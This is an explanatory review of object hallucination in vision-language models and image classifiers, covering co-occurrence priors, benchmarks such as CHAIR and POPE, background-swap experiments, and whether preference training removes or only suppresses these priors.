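# When learned co-occurrence priors override what an image shows: how to test for it, and whether preference training removes it

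## How a vision-language model can name an object that is not in the picture

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. Such models sometimes name things that the image does not contain, an error that researchers call object hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) documented this error in earlier captioning systems and found that most of the invented objects appeared in scenes where they would be expected.

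Suppose someone edits the sink out of a photograph of a kitchen, leaving plain worktop in its place and the stove, cabinets and window unchanged. Asked to describe the picture, a model writes that the kitchen has a stove, wooden cabinets and a sink below the window. This example is hypothetical, but the behaviour is well documented. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) covered up objects in ordinary photographs and asked several models for ten detailed descriptions of each picture. They collected about 800 pictures for which every model named the covered object at least half the time.

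The edited kitchen is a counterfactual scene, an image in which expected content is missing or contradicted while the rest stays typical. The untouched photograph is its matched image. The editing is necessary because "there is a sink" is correct for the matched image whether the model saw the sink or guessed it. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) gives this reason for generating its test images artificially: natural photographs follow the usual pairings of objects, so correct answers about them don't show whether a model understood the image or relied on statistics.

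### From pixels to words

Most current models have the same three parts, which *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in mathematical notation. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers describing what is there. A projector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted patches and the user's text as one long sequence.

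A vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the sequence. It then repeats the step with the longer sequence as input.

The stove and cabinets in the image can raise the score of "sink" even when there is no sink, and so can the word "kitchen" once the model has written it. If the model's own words have this effect, long descriptions should go wrong more often than short ones, and *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that hallucination grows with the length of the text. The 2018 captioning study found no obvious link between a system's average caption length and its hallucination rate, although the invented objects tended to come towards the end of the sentence. Their late position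 is weak evidence that earlier words caused the errors, because a description normally begins with whatever is large and obvious and leaves the doubtful items for last.

### What captions teach, and why it is useful

Rooms of the same type tend to contain the same objects. Michelle Greene counted pairs of objects in labelled photographs for *Statistics of high-level scene context*. The most common pair was counter and cabinet in kitchens, sink and faucet in bathrooms, and desk and chair in offices. A related study of human viewers, *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, separates two properties that make an object a good clue to a scene, frequency (almost all kitchens contain a stove) and specificity (stoves rarely occur elsewhere). Frequency matters most for the opposite inference, from the scene to the object. A kitchen is a very good clue that there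 is a sink, even though a sink is a poor clue that a room is a kitchen, since bathrooms have sinks too.

The model learns these regularities partly from captions. It is trained to predict the next word of a caption, and in a kitchen caption "sink" is likely even when the patch features contain little evidence of one. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the example of grass and sky, which occur together so often that a model may mention both when the image shows only grass. The mix of training images also matters. According to *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), the instruction data for early models came mostly from a single photograph collection, MSCOCO, in which a few frequent objects make up much of the content. The language model has also usually been trained on trillions of words of plain text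 before it is given any images, and that text presumably includes many descriptions of kitchens.

The result is a co-occurrence prior, a learned expectation that an object is present because its usual setting or the objects it usually appears with are present. This prior is visible in the scores a model gives to object words. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged these scores as a model captioned an image that contained a remote control, a bed and a person. Among objects absent from the image, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than those that appear with a remote less often.

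Relying on context is not a defect in itself. People do it too, and *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) found that context helps them most with small objects. Junker and Zarrieß (2024) tested its effect on machines in *Resilience through Scene Context in Visual Referring Expression Generation*. They trained small models to refer to a marked object in a photograph, replaced every pixel of that object with noise, and had people judge 200 of the resulting descriptions. A model that could see the surroundings named the hidden object adequately in 66% of cases, compared with 1.5% for a model that could not. Part of this success came from copying the name of a neighbouring object, since objects of one kind often appear in groups. For a hidden microwave in a kitchen, a variant given only a summary of the scene's contents answered "oven" and "stove top", which are wrong but plausible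 for the scene.

The same habit misleads models when an object does not fit its scene. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) replaced objects in photographs with others that suited the scene to varying degrees, such as a large piece of ham in place of an office laptop. When moderate noise covered the object, models still named it correctly about half the time if it was of the original kind, but almost never if it was a substitute of a different kind. When the noise covered the surroundings instead, models got better at naming the least fitting objects, and improved further as the noise increased. People show a milder form of this effect. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) found that unusual surroundings make objects harder for people to recognize, and that small objects are sometimes harder to recognize in unusual surroundings than with no surroundings at all.

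### Adding evidence and expectation

Yang and colleagues give a formula that makes the conflict precise. Let *z* = 1 mean that the model claims the object is present and *z* = 0 that it claims the object is absent. Let *v* be the image and *x* the text so far. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{p(z=1\mid x,v)}{p(z=0\mid x,v)}=\log\frac{p(v\mid z=1,x)}{p(v\mid z=0,x)}+\log\frac{p(z=1\mid x)}{p(z=0\mid x)}$$

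or, in words, log-odds of claiming the object = visual evidence term + prior term. Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of no claim, and the logarithm turns a multiplication into a sum. A positive term pushes towards "there is a sink" and a negative term pushes against it.

Suppose that in the edited kitchen the prior term is +3, or odds of about 20 to 1, so the model would claim a sink 95% of the time without looking at the worktop. Suppose also that the evidence term is −2, meaning the picture is about seven times more likely if there is no sink. The evidence is right and not especially weak, but the sum is +1, or odds of 2.7 to 1, so the model falsely claims a sink 73% of the time. With a neutral prior of 0, the same evidence would reduce that to 12%.

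Yang and colleagues let the prior depend only on the text, but in the kitchen much of the expectation comes from the stove and the cabinets, which are part of the image. It is therefore better to let *v* stand for only the stretch of worktop where the sink would be, and to include the rest of the scene with the text in *x*. The algebra does not change. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as a bird with an added leg, and asked models to count. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when they blanked out the background and kept only the altered object, which suggests that the scene belongs in *x*.

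As Yang and colleagues point out, real models do not store the two terms separately. A model has one network and one set of scores, and a researcher could not read "+3" off any part of it. The formula describes behaviour, and whether a given model's behaviour divides neatly into two such parts has to be tested.

### Four errors that look alike

A vision-language model can give a wrong answer about a picture for at least four reasons, and a benchmark that counts only wrong answers does not separate them.

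A model that reports a sink where there is none has invented an absent object. The error is also a prior override if the picture clearly shows otherwise and the model gives the expected answer anyway. The evidence against a sink is awkward to use because the picture shows only worktop where a basin might have been, and the model has to treat the basin's absence as information.

A model can also report a usual feature when the picture shows an unusual one. In the standard example, used in *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model says that a six-fingered hand has five fingers, even though the sixth is in plain view. Vo and colleagues found a very strong effect in five leading models of early 2025. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but they averaged about 1% accuracy when counting the legs of birds shown with three. This is also prior override,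 but the prior is about what a hand or a bird is like rather than which objects go together. A model might improve on one kind of error without improving on the other.

A model can also name an absent object because it failed to see the image clearly, and its answer alone doesn't distinguish this from override. *Seeing or Knowing?* notes that vision encoders tend to lose small objects and fine texture. If the picture is too small or dark to make out the worktop, the evidence term is close to 0 and the prior determines the answer. On the figures above, the model will answer "sink" 95% of the time, and in ordinary kitchens it will nearly always be right. That is a reasonable guess from poor information, and the remedy would be a better encoder or a sharper image.

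Finally, a model may accept a false premise in the prompt, such as "What colour is the sink?" when the picture has no sink. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) isolates this error by using only images whose objects the model had already counted correctly, then asking it to describe a larger number, such as four waterlilies where there are three. With two to four objects in the picture, the three models tested agreed with the prompt in roughly 20 to 40% of cases. Above four objects, the figure approached 80 to 90%, and one answer described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. This error doesn't require a co-occurrence prior, since four waterlilies are no more expected than three. It does get worse as the model becomes less sure of its own count, so it depends partly on how well the model perceives the image.

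In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure several of these causes on the same photographs. For each image, they asked about an object that was present (a bat, in a baseball scene), an absent object unrelated to the scene (a statue), and an absent object that usually accompanies the things in it (a baseball cap). A fourth question assumed that the last object was there and asked for a detail, such as which logo was on the batter's cap. On one set of images, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 92.5% on present objects, 97.9% on unrelated absent ones and 86.8% on plausible absent ones, but it rejected the false assumption in the fourth question only 59.3% of the time. An older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored only 54.6% on plausible absent objects.

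Khayatan and colleagues interpret the high scores on the first two questions as evidence that the models see well enough, and they attribute the later drops to the prior and the prompt. The drops are real, but the high scores are weaker evidence about vision than they seem. A model whose prior links baseball games with bats but not with statues would do well on both questions without using the image. A different kind of experiment is needed to show that a model detected the bare worktop but answered from its prior anyway.

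### Removal or suppression

Preference training is further training that makes a model favour chosen responses over rejected ones, and it is now often used to try to stop models from naming absent objects. Suppose that after such training the model describes the edited kitchen without mentioning the sink. The training may have strengthened the evidence term in the formula from −2 to −5, or weakened the prior term from +3 to 0. Or it may have left both terms unchanged and taught the model to subtract 3 whenever the request is for a detailed description. In all three cases the log-odds are −2 and the probability of the false claim drops to 12%.

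The differences appear in other cases. With the prior at 0, the model would mention a half-hidden sink that contributes +0.5 of evidence 62% of the time, compared with 97% for the old model. Yang and colleagues expect some loss of this kind when a model has to fill gaps from common sense. With the subtraction, the model would report the false sink again if the user instead asked "Is there a sink?"

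Removal means that the prior no longer affects how the model describes a clear image, whatever the scene or the wording of the question. The model may still associate kitchens with sinks, and may still use that association when the picture is blurred. Suppression means that the prior is as strong as before, and training only keeps it from affecting the answer under some conditions. A correct description of one kitchen is consistent with both, and so is a higher average score on a test that resembles the training data. Telling them apart requires scenes and questions for which they predict different answers. It is still an open question whether preference training has so far achieved removal or suppression.

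## Measuring whether false objects follow co-occurrence in ordinary photographs

A researcher who suspects that a model guesses from co-occurrence can start without editing any images. The researcher has the model describe a large set of photographs whose contents people have already labelled, then lists the objects that each description names and marks as false any that are missing from the labels. The last step is to check whether the false objects usually appear with the objects that are in the picture. Most published measurements of this kind come from captioning systems of 2018 and vision-language models of 2023. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the published error rates are out of date, but researchers still use the methods.

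### Counting the false objects

The standard count is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* introduced. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR per object}=\frac{\text{false objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \text{CHAIR per caption}=\frac{\text{captions with a false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a woman on the phone. One system wrote that she was sitting on a bench, but there was no bench, so one of the three objects in its caption (a person, a phone and a bench) is false. A second system wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone, and both of those objects are real. Across the two captions, CHAIR is 1/5 (20%) per object and 1/2 (50%) per caption.

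The count covers only the 80 types of object that annotators outlined in the MSCOCO photographs. A list of synonyms links other words to these types, so that "player" counts as a person, and a rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or if any human-written caption for the photograph mentions it. Using only one of these sources raised the measured rate because correct mentions counted as false. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and caption writers leave out much of what is there.

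On this measure, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from the 2018 systems contained a false object. The word "kitchen" often came just before a false "sink", and captions for pictures of cats tended to include a false laptop. The paper also tested four systems on a split of the data in which no pair of objects appeared in both the training and test captions. Three of the four did worse, and in one typical case the share of captions with a false object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. The fourth did better, but its object detector had seen the test images during training. One would expect the rise if the systems had learned which objects go together, although new combinations may also be harder to describe for other reasons.

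CHAIR depends heavily on how much a model writes. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* gave the same images to LLaVA, an early vision-language model, with two similar prompts. LLaVA named a false object in 33% of its answers when asked for a "short caption" and in 63% when asked for a "brief description". Its average answer grew from 64 words to 91. Another model, InstructBLIP, scored only about 3%, but its answers averaged eight words. Researchers also use CHAIR to judge models after preference training, and a model can improve its score by writing less.

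### Asking about objects that are absent

To avoid this problem, the same paper proposed a test called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). It consists of existence questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", about 500 MSCOCO photographs. Each photograph gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three sampling schemes:

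- Random sampling picks any absent object.
- Popular sampling picks the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- Adversarial sampling picks the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph.

For a kitchen without a sink, random sampling might produce a question about a kite, popular sampling one about a person, and adversarial sampling one about the sink. If a model relies on co-occurrence, it should wrongly answer "yes" most often under adversarial sampling. The published scores make it possible to work out how often two of the models did so:

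| Wrong "yes" answers about absent objects | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27% | 46% | 50% |

The other three models answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions under every scheme, so their results contain almost no information about co-occurrence.

The order of the columns fits the co-occurrence account, but for MiniGPT-4 most of the increase came from the switch from random to popular objects, which are chosen without regard to what is in the photograph. Moving from popular to adversarial sampling added only 4 points for MiniGPT-4, though it added 13 for InstructBLIP. Even that increase may partly reflect how common the objects are, because adversarial sampling ranks objects by how often they appear with a given object, and common objects appear often with almost everything.

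The paper's analysis of free descriptions has the same weakness. It ranks the 80 object types by how often they appear in the dataset and finds that the 30 most common make up 69% to 77% of all false objects, depending on the model. It doesn't give the same figure for correctly mentioned objects. The 30 most common types presumably make up most of those too, and if their share were 85%, the false objects would be less typical of the dataset than the correct ones.

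A second analysis covered only photographs containing a dining table. The ten objects that most often appear with dining tables accounted for 54% to 72% of the false objects in the descriptions. Across all photographs, the ten most common object types accounted for 43% to 57%. The higher share is some evidence that co-occurrence matters beyond overall frequency, but the two ranges come from different sets of photographs. A fairer comparison would apply both rankings to the photographs with dining tables.

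The models' answers to POPE's questions mostly matched their free descriptions of the images. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects it had named in its descriptions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. Preference training could weaken this agreement if it changed the descriptions but not the answers.

### Scoring how well the named objects go together

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* measured companionship directly with a co-occurrence score for each description:

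$$\text{CoScore}=\sum_{a\ \text{false}}\ \sum_{b\neq a}\frac{|S(a)\cap S(b)|}{|S(a)|+|S(b)|}$$

Here *a* runs over the false objects in the description and *b* over all the other objects in it, true or false. *S*(*a*) is the set of descriptions that mention *a*, and the vertical bars stand for the size of a set. If 100 descriptions mention a sink, 80 mention a stove and 60 mention both, a false sink in a description that also mentions a stove adds 60/(100 + 80), or about 0.33, to the score. Two objects that are always mentioned together would add 0.5, the maximum.

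The researchers had MiniGPT-4 describe 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and found that descriptions with false objects tended to have higher scores than descriptions without them. The formula as printed guarantees this result, because its first sum runs only over false objects, so a description without any scores zero. If the researchers summed over all objects instead, the comparison would be more informative, but the score would still grow with the number of objects named. Longer descriptions name more objects and also have more chances to name a false one. Averaging the score over pairs of objects would stop it from rising just because a description names more objects.

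The paper also offers a theorem about a simplified model with two objects, according to which fewer joint appearances in the training data lead to fewer errors. The last step of the proof does not hold as printed. The error rate it arrives at simplifies to

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{A}{\sqrt{A+2\kappa/\rho}}\right)$$

where *ρ* is the share of training examples that contain both objects, *A* is the strength of the signal that identifies them, *κ* is a constant and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. This expression falls as *ρ* rises, and the theorem needs it to rise.

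An earlier paper, *Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021), inspired the score. Its approach was more informative because it changed the object pairs in the training data. The researchers swapped objects in the captions used to train two captioning systems, favouring pairs that were rare in the data, so a person playing with a dog might become a fork playing with a dog. For the swaps to make sense, the systems also needed a list of the objects in the picture as input, which the researchers altered to match.

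In the first system, the share of captions with a false object fell from 10.1% to 6.4% when the researchers added the list of objects, and then to 5.9% when they also evened out the pairs with swaps. In the second, it fell from 9.1% to 7.1% and then to 6.2%. Better information about the image therefore reduced false objects much more than weaker co-occurrence did. The swaps came in a further round of training, and that extra training may account for some of the last 0.5 to 0.9 points. But the swaps covered only half of the training examples on average, and a system that had already learned the usual pairs may need more swaps to unlearn them.

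### The effect of text already written

The objects that make "sink" seem likely can be in the picture or already named in the model's description. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, tested whether the objects already named have an effect. They asked two 2023 models to describe 2,000 MSCOCO photographs, and compared each false object with the objects named before it. In 20% of cases for LLaVA and 16% for mPLUG-Owl, the false object was the one that appeared most often with at least one of those earlier objects in the training data.

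Datta and Sundararaman conclude that earlier objects can influence later errors, but their figures do not establish this. They do not report how often a match would arise by chance, and a description that has already named five objects gives a false object up to five companions to match. The earlier objects may also be present in the image. If a model correctly names a stove and then adds a sink that isn't there, the error could come from the word "stove" in the description or from the stove in the image.

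The same paper proposes a set of scores called CAOS (context-aware object similarities). These use word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for related words. The first score is a false object's similarity to the closest real object in the image. The second also allows matches with objects named earlier in the description, and the third uses the three most frequent objects in the training data. With one common set of embeddings, LLaVA's averages were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.50. The second score can never be lower than the first, because it includes the same real objects. Across five models it was only 0.02 to 0.05 higher, so earlier text added little. The third score was the highest for all five, which again suggests that false objects follow frequency more than co-occurrence. Many of the false objects were themselves among the three most frequent types, which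 raised the third score because an object matches itself perfectly.

An experiment in the 2018 paper *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* provides better evidence. The paper compared a captioning system with a copy that could not write the names of absent objects. Given the same picture, the two versions wrote identical text until the first false object, but the remaining words differed in 47.3% of cases. Sometimes one error led to another, as when falsely mentioning a cat led the system to falsely mention a chair. This shows that a false word can change what follows, but the paper does not report how often the change was another false object.

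The usual explanation for why false objects come late in long descriptions is that errors accumulate as the text grows. Zheng, Qian and colleagues tested this on three models and 500 MSCOCO photographs in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, a 2025 conference paper. In one condition they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details. False objects appeared earlier in the answer in both conditions, and adding more sentences to the prompt moved them earlier still.

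Zheng and colleagues conclude that length itself is not the cause. They argue that a model that has run out of objects it can recognize names others that would fit the context. The result is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that descriptions leave doubtful objects for last. If the prompt has already covered the obvious objects, the model mentions the doubtful ones earlier, whether or not the added sentences make any particular object more likely.

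Another result from Zheng and colleagues ties false objects to what a model expects of a scene. They gave the models five different prompts for each image, and only about 30% of the false mentions concerned objects that came up under just one prompt. The rest recurred, so they did not depend on the wording of a single prompt. Some may not have been errors, since a real object missing from the labels would also recur.

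The researchers then asked the models to imagine what might lie just outside the frame, and used the answers to predict which objects in a description were false. When comparing a false object with a real one, the method assigned the false one a higher suspicion score 77.5% of the time for LLaVA-1.5, 81.3% for Qwen-VL and 60.5% for MiniGPT-4 (chance is 50%). This comes closer to measuring the model's own prior than any count of training captions does, but the scores also reflect what the model reported seeing, because the method lowered them for objects that the model cited as visible.

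### Relations between objects

Models can also be wrong about how objects relate to each other. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a test of 11,651 yes/no questions about relations and looked for three kinds of co-occurrence:

- Two relations can go together. Where a man swings a bat, he often also stands in dirt.
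- A subject can go with a relation, as a chef goes with cooking.
- A relation can go with an object, as riding goes with a bike.

In the one plotted example of each kind, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly accepted relations more often when they co-occur more often in captions. Shown a person holding a hair dryer without using it, the model answered that the person was drying their hair. It also had trouble telling someone walking a bike from someone riding one, though it could tell a bike from a motorbike. When shown a cat in a football kit next to a ball, the model agreed that a "soccer player" was kicking the ball, but answered correctly when the question said "cat". The picture was the same both times, so the word in the question must have made the difference.

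All four models that Wu and colleagues tested did worse on relations than on objects. LLaVA-1.5, for example, answered 71% of relation questions and 78% of object questions correctly. This may be because captions contain less information about relations. The MSCOCO captions average 3.6 object words but only 1.3 relation words, and 97,522 of the 591,753 captions contain no relation words. The accuracy gap is only a rough guide, since the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard in other ways.

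### Why this evidence is only correlational

Except for the experiments that changed the training data, the prompt or the text, these studies compare false objects with patterns in existing photographs. At least three things other than learned co-occurrence priors could make the false objects match those patterns.

Common objects are both frequent and frequently paired. Imagine 1,000 descriptions, of which 200 mention a table, and compare the table with three other objects:

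| Object (descriptions that mention it) | Together with table | Expected by chance | Contribution to co-occurrence score | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (500) | 100 | 100 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Fork (60) | 50 | 12 | 0.19 | 4.2 |
| Clock (50) | 10 | 10 | 0.04 | 1.0 |

In these invented figures, only the fork appears with tables more often than chance predicts. Yet ranking objects by raw counts, as POPE's adversarial sampling does, puts the person first. The co-occurrence score puts the fork first, but it is more than three times as high for the person as for the clock, although both appear with tables exactly as often as chance predicts. A model that added common objects to its descriptions at random would therefore seem to follow co-occurrence. Dividing by the number expected by chance, as in the last column, corrects for this.

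Labels also miss real objects. When *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* replaced the human labels for MSCOCO images with those of an automatic tool, InstructBLIP's accuracy under adversarial sampling fell from 74% to 63%. The paper attributes the fall to the tool's finer labels. Omissions are a particular problem for this measurement because they are not random. An object that annotators overlook in a kitchen is more likely to be a half-hidden sink than a kite. A model that correctly reports the sink is then scored as having named a false object that is highly typical of kitchens. The software that reads the descriptions also makes errors. In a check of 100 captions, Datta and Sundararaman found that the usual word-matching rules detected only 59% of the objects named.

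The third problem is position. False objects tend to come late in a description, so there are more earlier objects with which they might commonly co-occur. The tenth object named can be paired with nine earlier objects, while the second can be paired with only one. This problem affects the 20% and 16% figures for earlier text, but not POPE, because each of its questions stands alone.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons of attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes a word, can be badly misleading if they ignore where in the description each object is named. Earlier researchers had reported that models give the image more attention when they name real objects than when they name false ones, which would make low attention a useful warning sign. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, tested on 5,000 MSCOCO images, this held when all positions were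 pooled. But when objects at the same position were compared, the false ones received as much image attention as the real ones, or more, at most positions.

Both results are correct. The pooled average for real or false objects is a weighted sum over positions:

$$\text{average attention}=\sum_{t}(\text{share of these objects at position }t)\times(\text{their average attention at }t)$$

A model's attention to the image falls as its description goes on, and real objects appear earlier in the text than false ones. Suppose real objects get an average attention of 0.30 early in the text and 0.10 late, while false objects get 0.32 and 0.12. False objects get more attention in both parts, but if 80% of real objects and only 20% of false ones appear early, the pooled averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for false ones. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

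Controlling for position was not enough either, because models attend to the image more when they first mention an object, and they tend to mention false objects only once. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference nearly disappeared. The same data thus supported three different conclusions about attention, depending on what the researchers controlled for.

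HaloProbe does not show that the link between false objects and co-occurrence would vanish in the same way. A study of that link would have to control for position, number of mentions and object frequency, and it could still miss an unknown confounder. Comparing counterfactual scenes with their matched images addresses the problem more directly. POPE does not allow this comparison because it has neither edited images nor control pairs, as He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* when comparing benchmarks.

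## Testing image classifiers and detectors that have no language model

The vision-language models and captioning systems discussed so far all write text, so the objects they wrongly report could come entirely from what they have learned about language. Researchers had already found similar errors in systems that don't write text. An image classifier chooses labels for a whole picture from a fixed list, and a detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds. If these systems also rely on the setting to identify objects, the co-occurrence prior does not need a language model.

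### How labels teach a classifier the setting

A classifier learns from pictures paired with labels. The label "skis" means that skis appear somewhere in the picture, but doesn't mark which pixels they occupy. Training strengthens any visual feature that helps predict the label, whether it comes from the skis, the snow or the skier. In one labelled collection, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted 2,209 pictures of skis with a person and only 29 without one. Because nearly 99% of the ski pictures include a person, a classifier loses very little accuracy by treating a person on snow as part of what skis look like.

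The classifier may then miss skis leaning against a wall, or report skis when someone is standing in the snow without any. The second error corresponds to the false sink, but most of the experiments below measure the first.

### Unfamiliar places and pasted objects

Wildlife cameras stay in one place and photograph whatever moves past, so the background hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from ten such cameras in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures the same cameras took on other days and on pictures from nine new cameras. It misidentified the animal in 19% of the pictures from the familiar cameras and 41% of those from the new ones.

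Background can't explain the whole difference. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rate fell to 8% in familiar places and 20% in new ones. A crop keeps a little background, but new places also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. Detectors, which had to put a box around the animal, lost much less accuracy. Researchers still use these photographs to test how well models perform in an unfamiliar region, as in *WildIng* (2026).

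In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant at different positions in a photograph of a living room. A leading detector often missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books elsewhere in the room, and relabelled a real chair as a couch.

The researchers then moved pasted objects across 29 photographs and compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after. By a fairly loose criterion, the pasted object disturbed the original detections at 20.6% of positions. The figure was 4.5% when the pasted object covered none of the original objects, so covering them probably caused much of the disturbance.

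The remaining errors need not reflect a prior about elephants and living rooms. Copying an object to another spot in the same photograph also caused errors, and pasted objects have unnatural edges. Detectors also pick up features from the pixels around an object. One detector labelled a half-hidden cat a zebra. The label changed to "cat" only when the researchers blanked out everything except the cat, and adding random noise outside the cat's bounding box then changed it to "dog".

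*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used image-generation software to add objects to images of roads. It tested Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names. Whether the detector missed an object depended more on where the object was than on what it was. Tests with pasted objects thus show that detectors are sensitive to surroundings, but they are poor evidence about which objects a detector has learned to associate with each other.

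### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They sorted pictures into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects, then cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture. The new background came either from the same group, so a bird stayed in a typical bird scene, or from a group chosen at random. Both kinds of image contain cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in classifier accuracy between them measures the effect of the background.

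Classifiers trained on the nine groups were 13 to 22 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds, and those trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 points less accurate. Xiao and colleagues also trained classifiers on backgrounds alone, and these labelled about 40 to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A classifier trained only on objects without backgrounds labelled about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, because the size of the patch that replaced the object was a clue to the label.

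The paper reports that backgrounds can fool a classifier on 87.5% of objects. This is a worst-case figure, because it counts an object if even one of the available backgrounds makes the classifier answer with the background's group instead of the object's. The most misleading insect background made the classifier answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

Xiao and colleagues also weakened this reliance on backgrounds by training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. The resulting classifier scored 17.3 points higher on such images than one trained on the originals, and it classified only 15% correctly from backgrounds alone. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that kept the object and changed the background. For a classifier, this is close to removing the prior, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

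### Objects without their usual companions

Singh and colleagues looked at pairs of objects instead of backgrounds. They measured how much a classifier's confidence in an object *b* depends on a companion *z*:

$$\text{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\text{average predicted probability of }b\text{ in pictures with }b\text{ and }z}{\text{average predicted probability of }b\text{ in pictures with }b\text{ but not }z}$$

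A ratio of 3 would mean that the classifier gives skis three times the probability when a person is also in the picture. The researchers took the 20 pairs with the strongest bias and tested the classifier on pictures with and without the companion. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well it ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't, was 66.2 with the companions and 24.5 without.

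The difference is large, but average precision probably exaggerates it. Average precision tends to be lower when there are few pictures to find, and pictures of an object without its usual companions are rare by design. Those pictures also tend to show the object from less common angles.

Singh and colleagues then tried to separate the features of an object from those of its context. Just before it answers, the classifier has reduced the picture to a list of numbers, *x*, which it multiplies by learned weights, *W*, to get a score for each label. They split the list at random into two halves:

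$$\text{scores}=W_o^{\top}x_o+W_s^{\top}x_s$$

When a training picture showed skis without a person, the method replaced *x*<sub>s</sub> with its recent average and left *W*<sub>s</sub> unchanged, so only the first half could learn from that picture, where no person was present. All other pictures trained both halves. Because pictures of skis alone are rare, each one also counted about 8.7 times as much (√(2209/29)).

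This raised the score without companions from 24.5 to 28.8 and left the score with companions almost unchanged, at 66.0. Weighting the rare pictures ten times as heavily raised the score without companions slightly more, to 30.4, but lowered the score with companions by more than five points. Heat maps suggested that, after training, the first half responded to the object and the second to its surroundings. Both halves still contribute to every answer, so the method improves the classifier's information about the object but does not remove the context.

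The gains may also be less reliable than they look. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) failed to reproduce some of the improvements on animal attributes. In one case, the score rose from 36.5 to 55.0 in the original study but fell from 42.7 to 41.1 in the replication.

### Encoders that learn from captions

Many vision-language models use a vision encoder from CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training makes their outputs more similar for a picture and its own caption and less similar for mismatched pairs. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo" and picks the closest. CLIP writes no text, but its training involves language. Tests of CLIP can therefore show whether a prior is present before a language model receives the image, but not whether the prior came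 from pictures alone.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced a test called CounterAnimal in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst. That model recognized 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% on grass. Across all the animals, its accuracy was 30 percentage points lower on the harder backgrounds, but choosing the backgrounds by that model's results guaranteed some of the gap. CLIP models that weren't used to choose the backgrounds provide better evidence. Their accuracy fell by 9 to 24 points, including 13 points for the encoder used in LLaVA-1.5.

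Wang and colleagues explain the result in much the same way as the skis example. If most pictures captioned "polar bear" show snow, training a model to match pictures to captions also teaches it to associate snow with the words "polar bear". They conclude that ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which lost 8 to 20 points, are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. However, they used a CLIP model to choose the photographs, so the test is bound to over-represent CLIP's weaknesses. *From What to How* (2025), which used different misleading cues, found CLIP more robust than simple classifiers.

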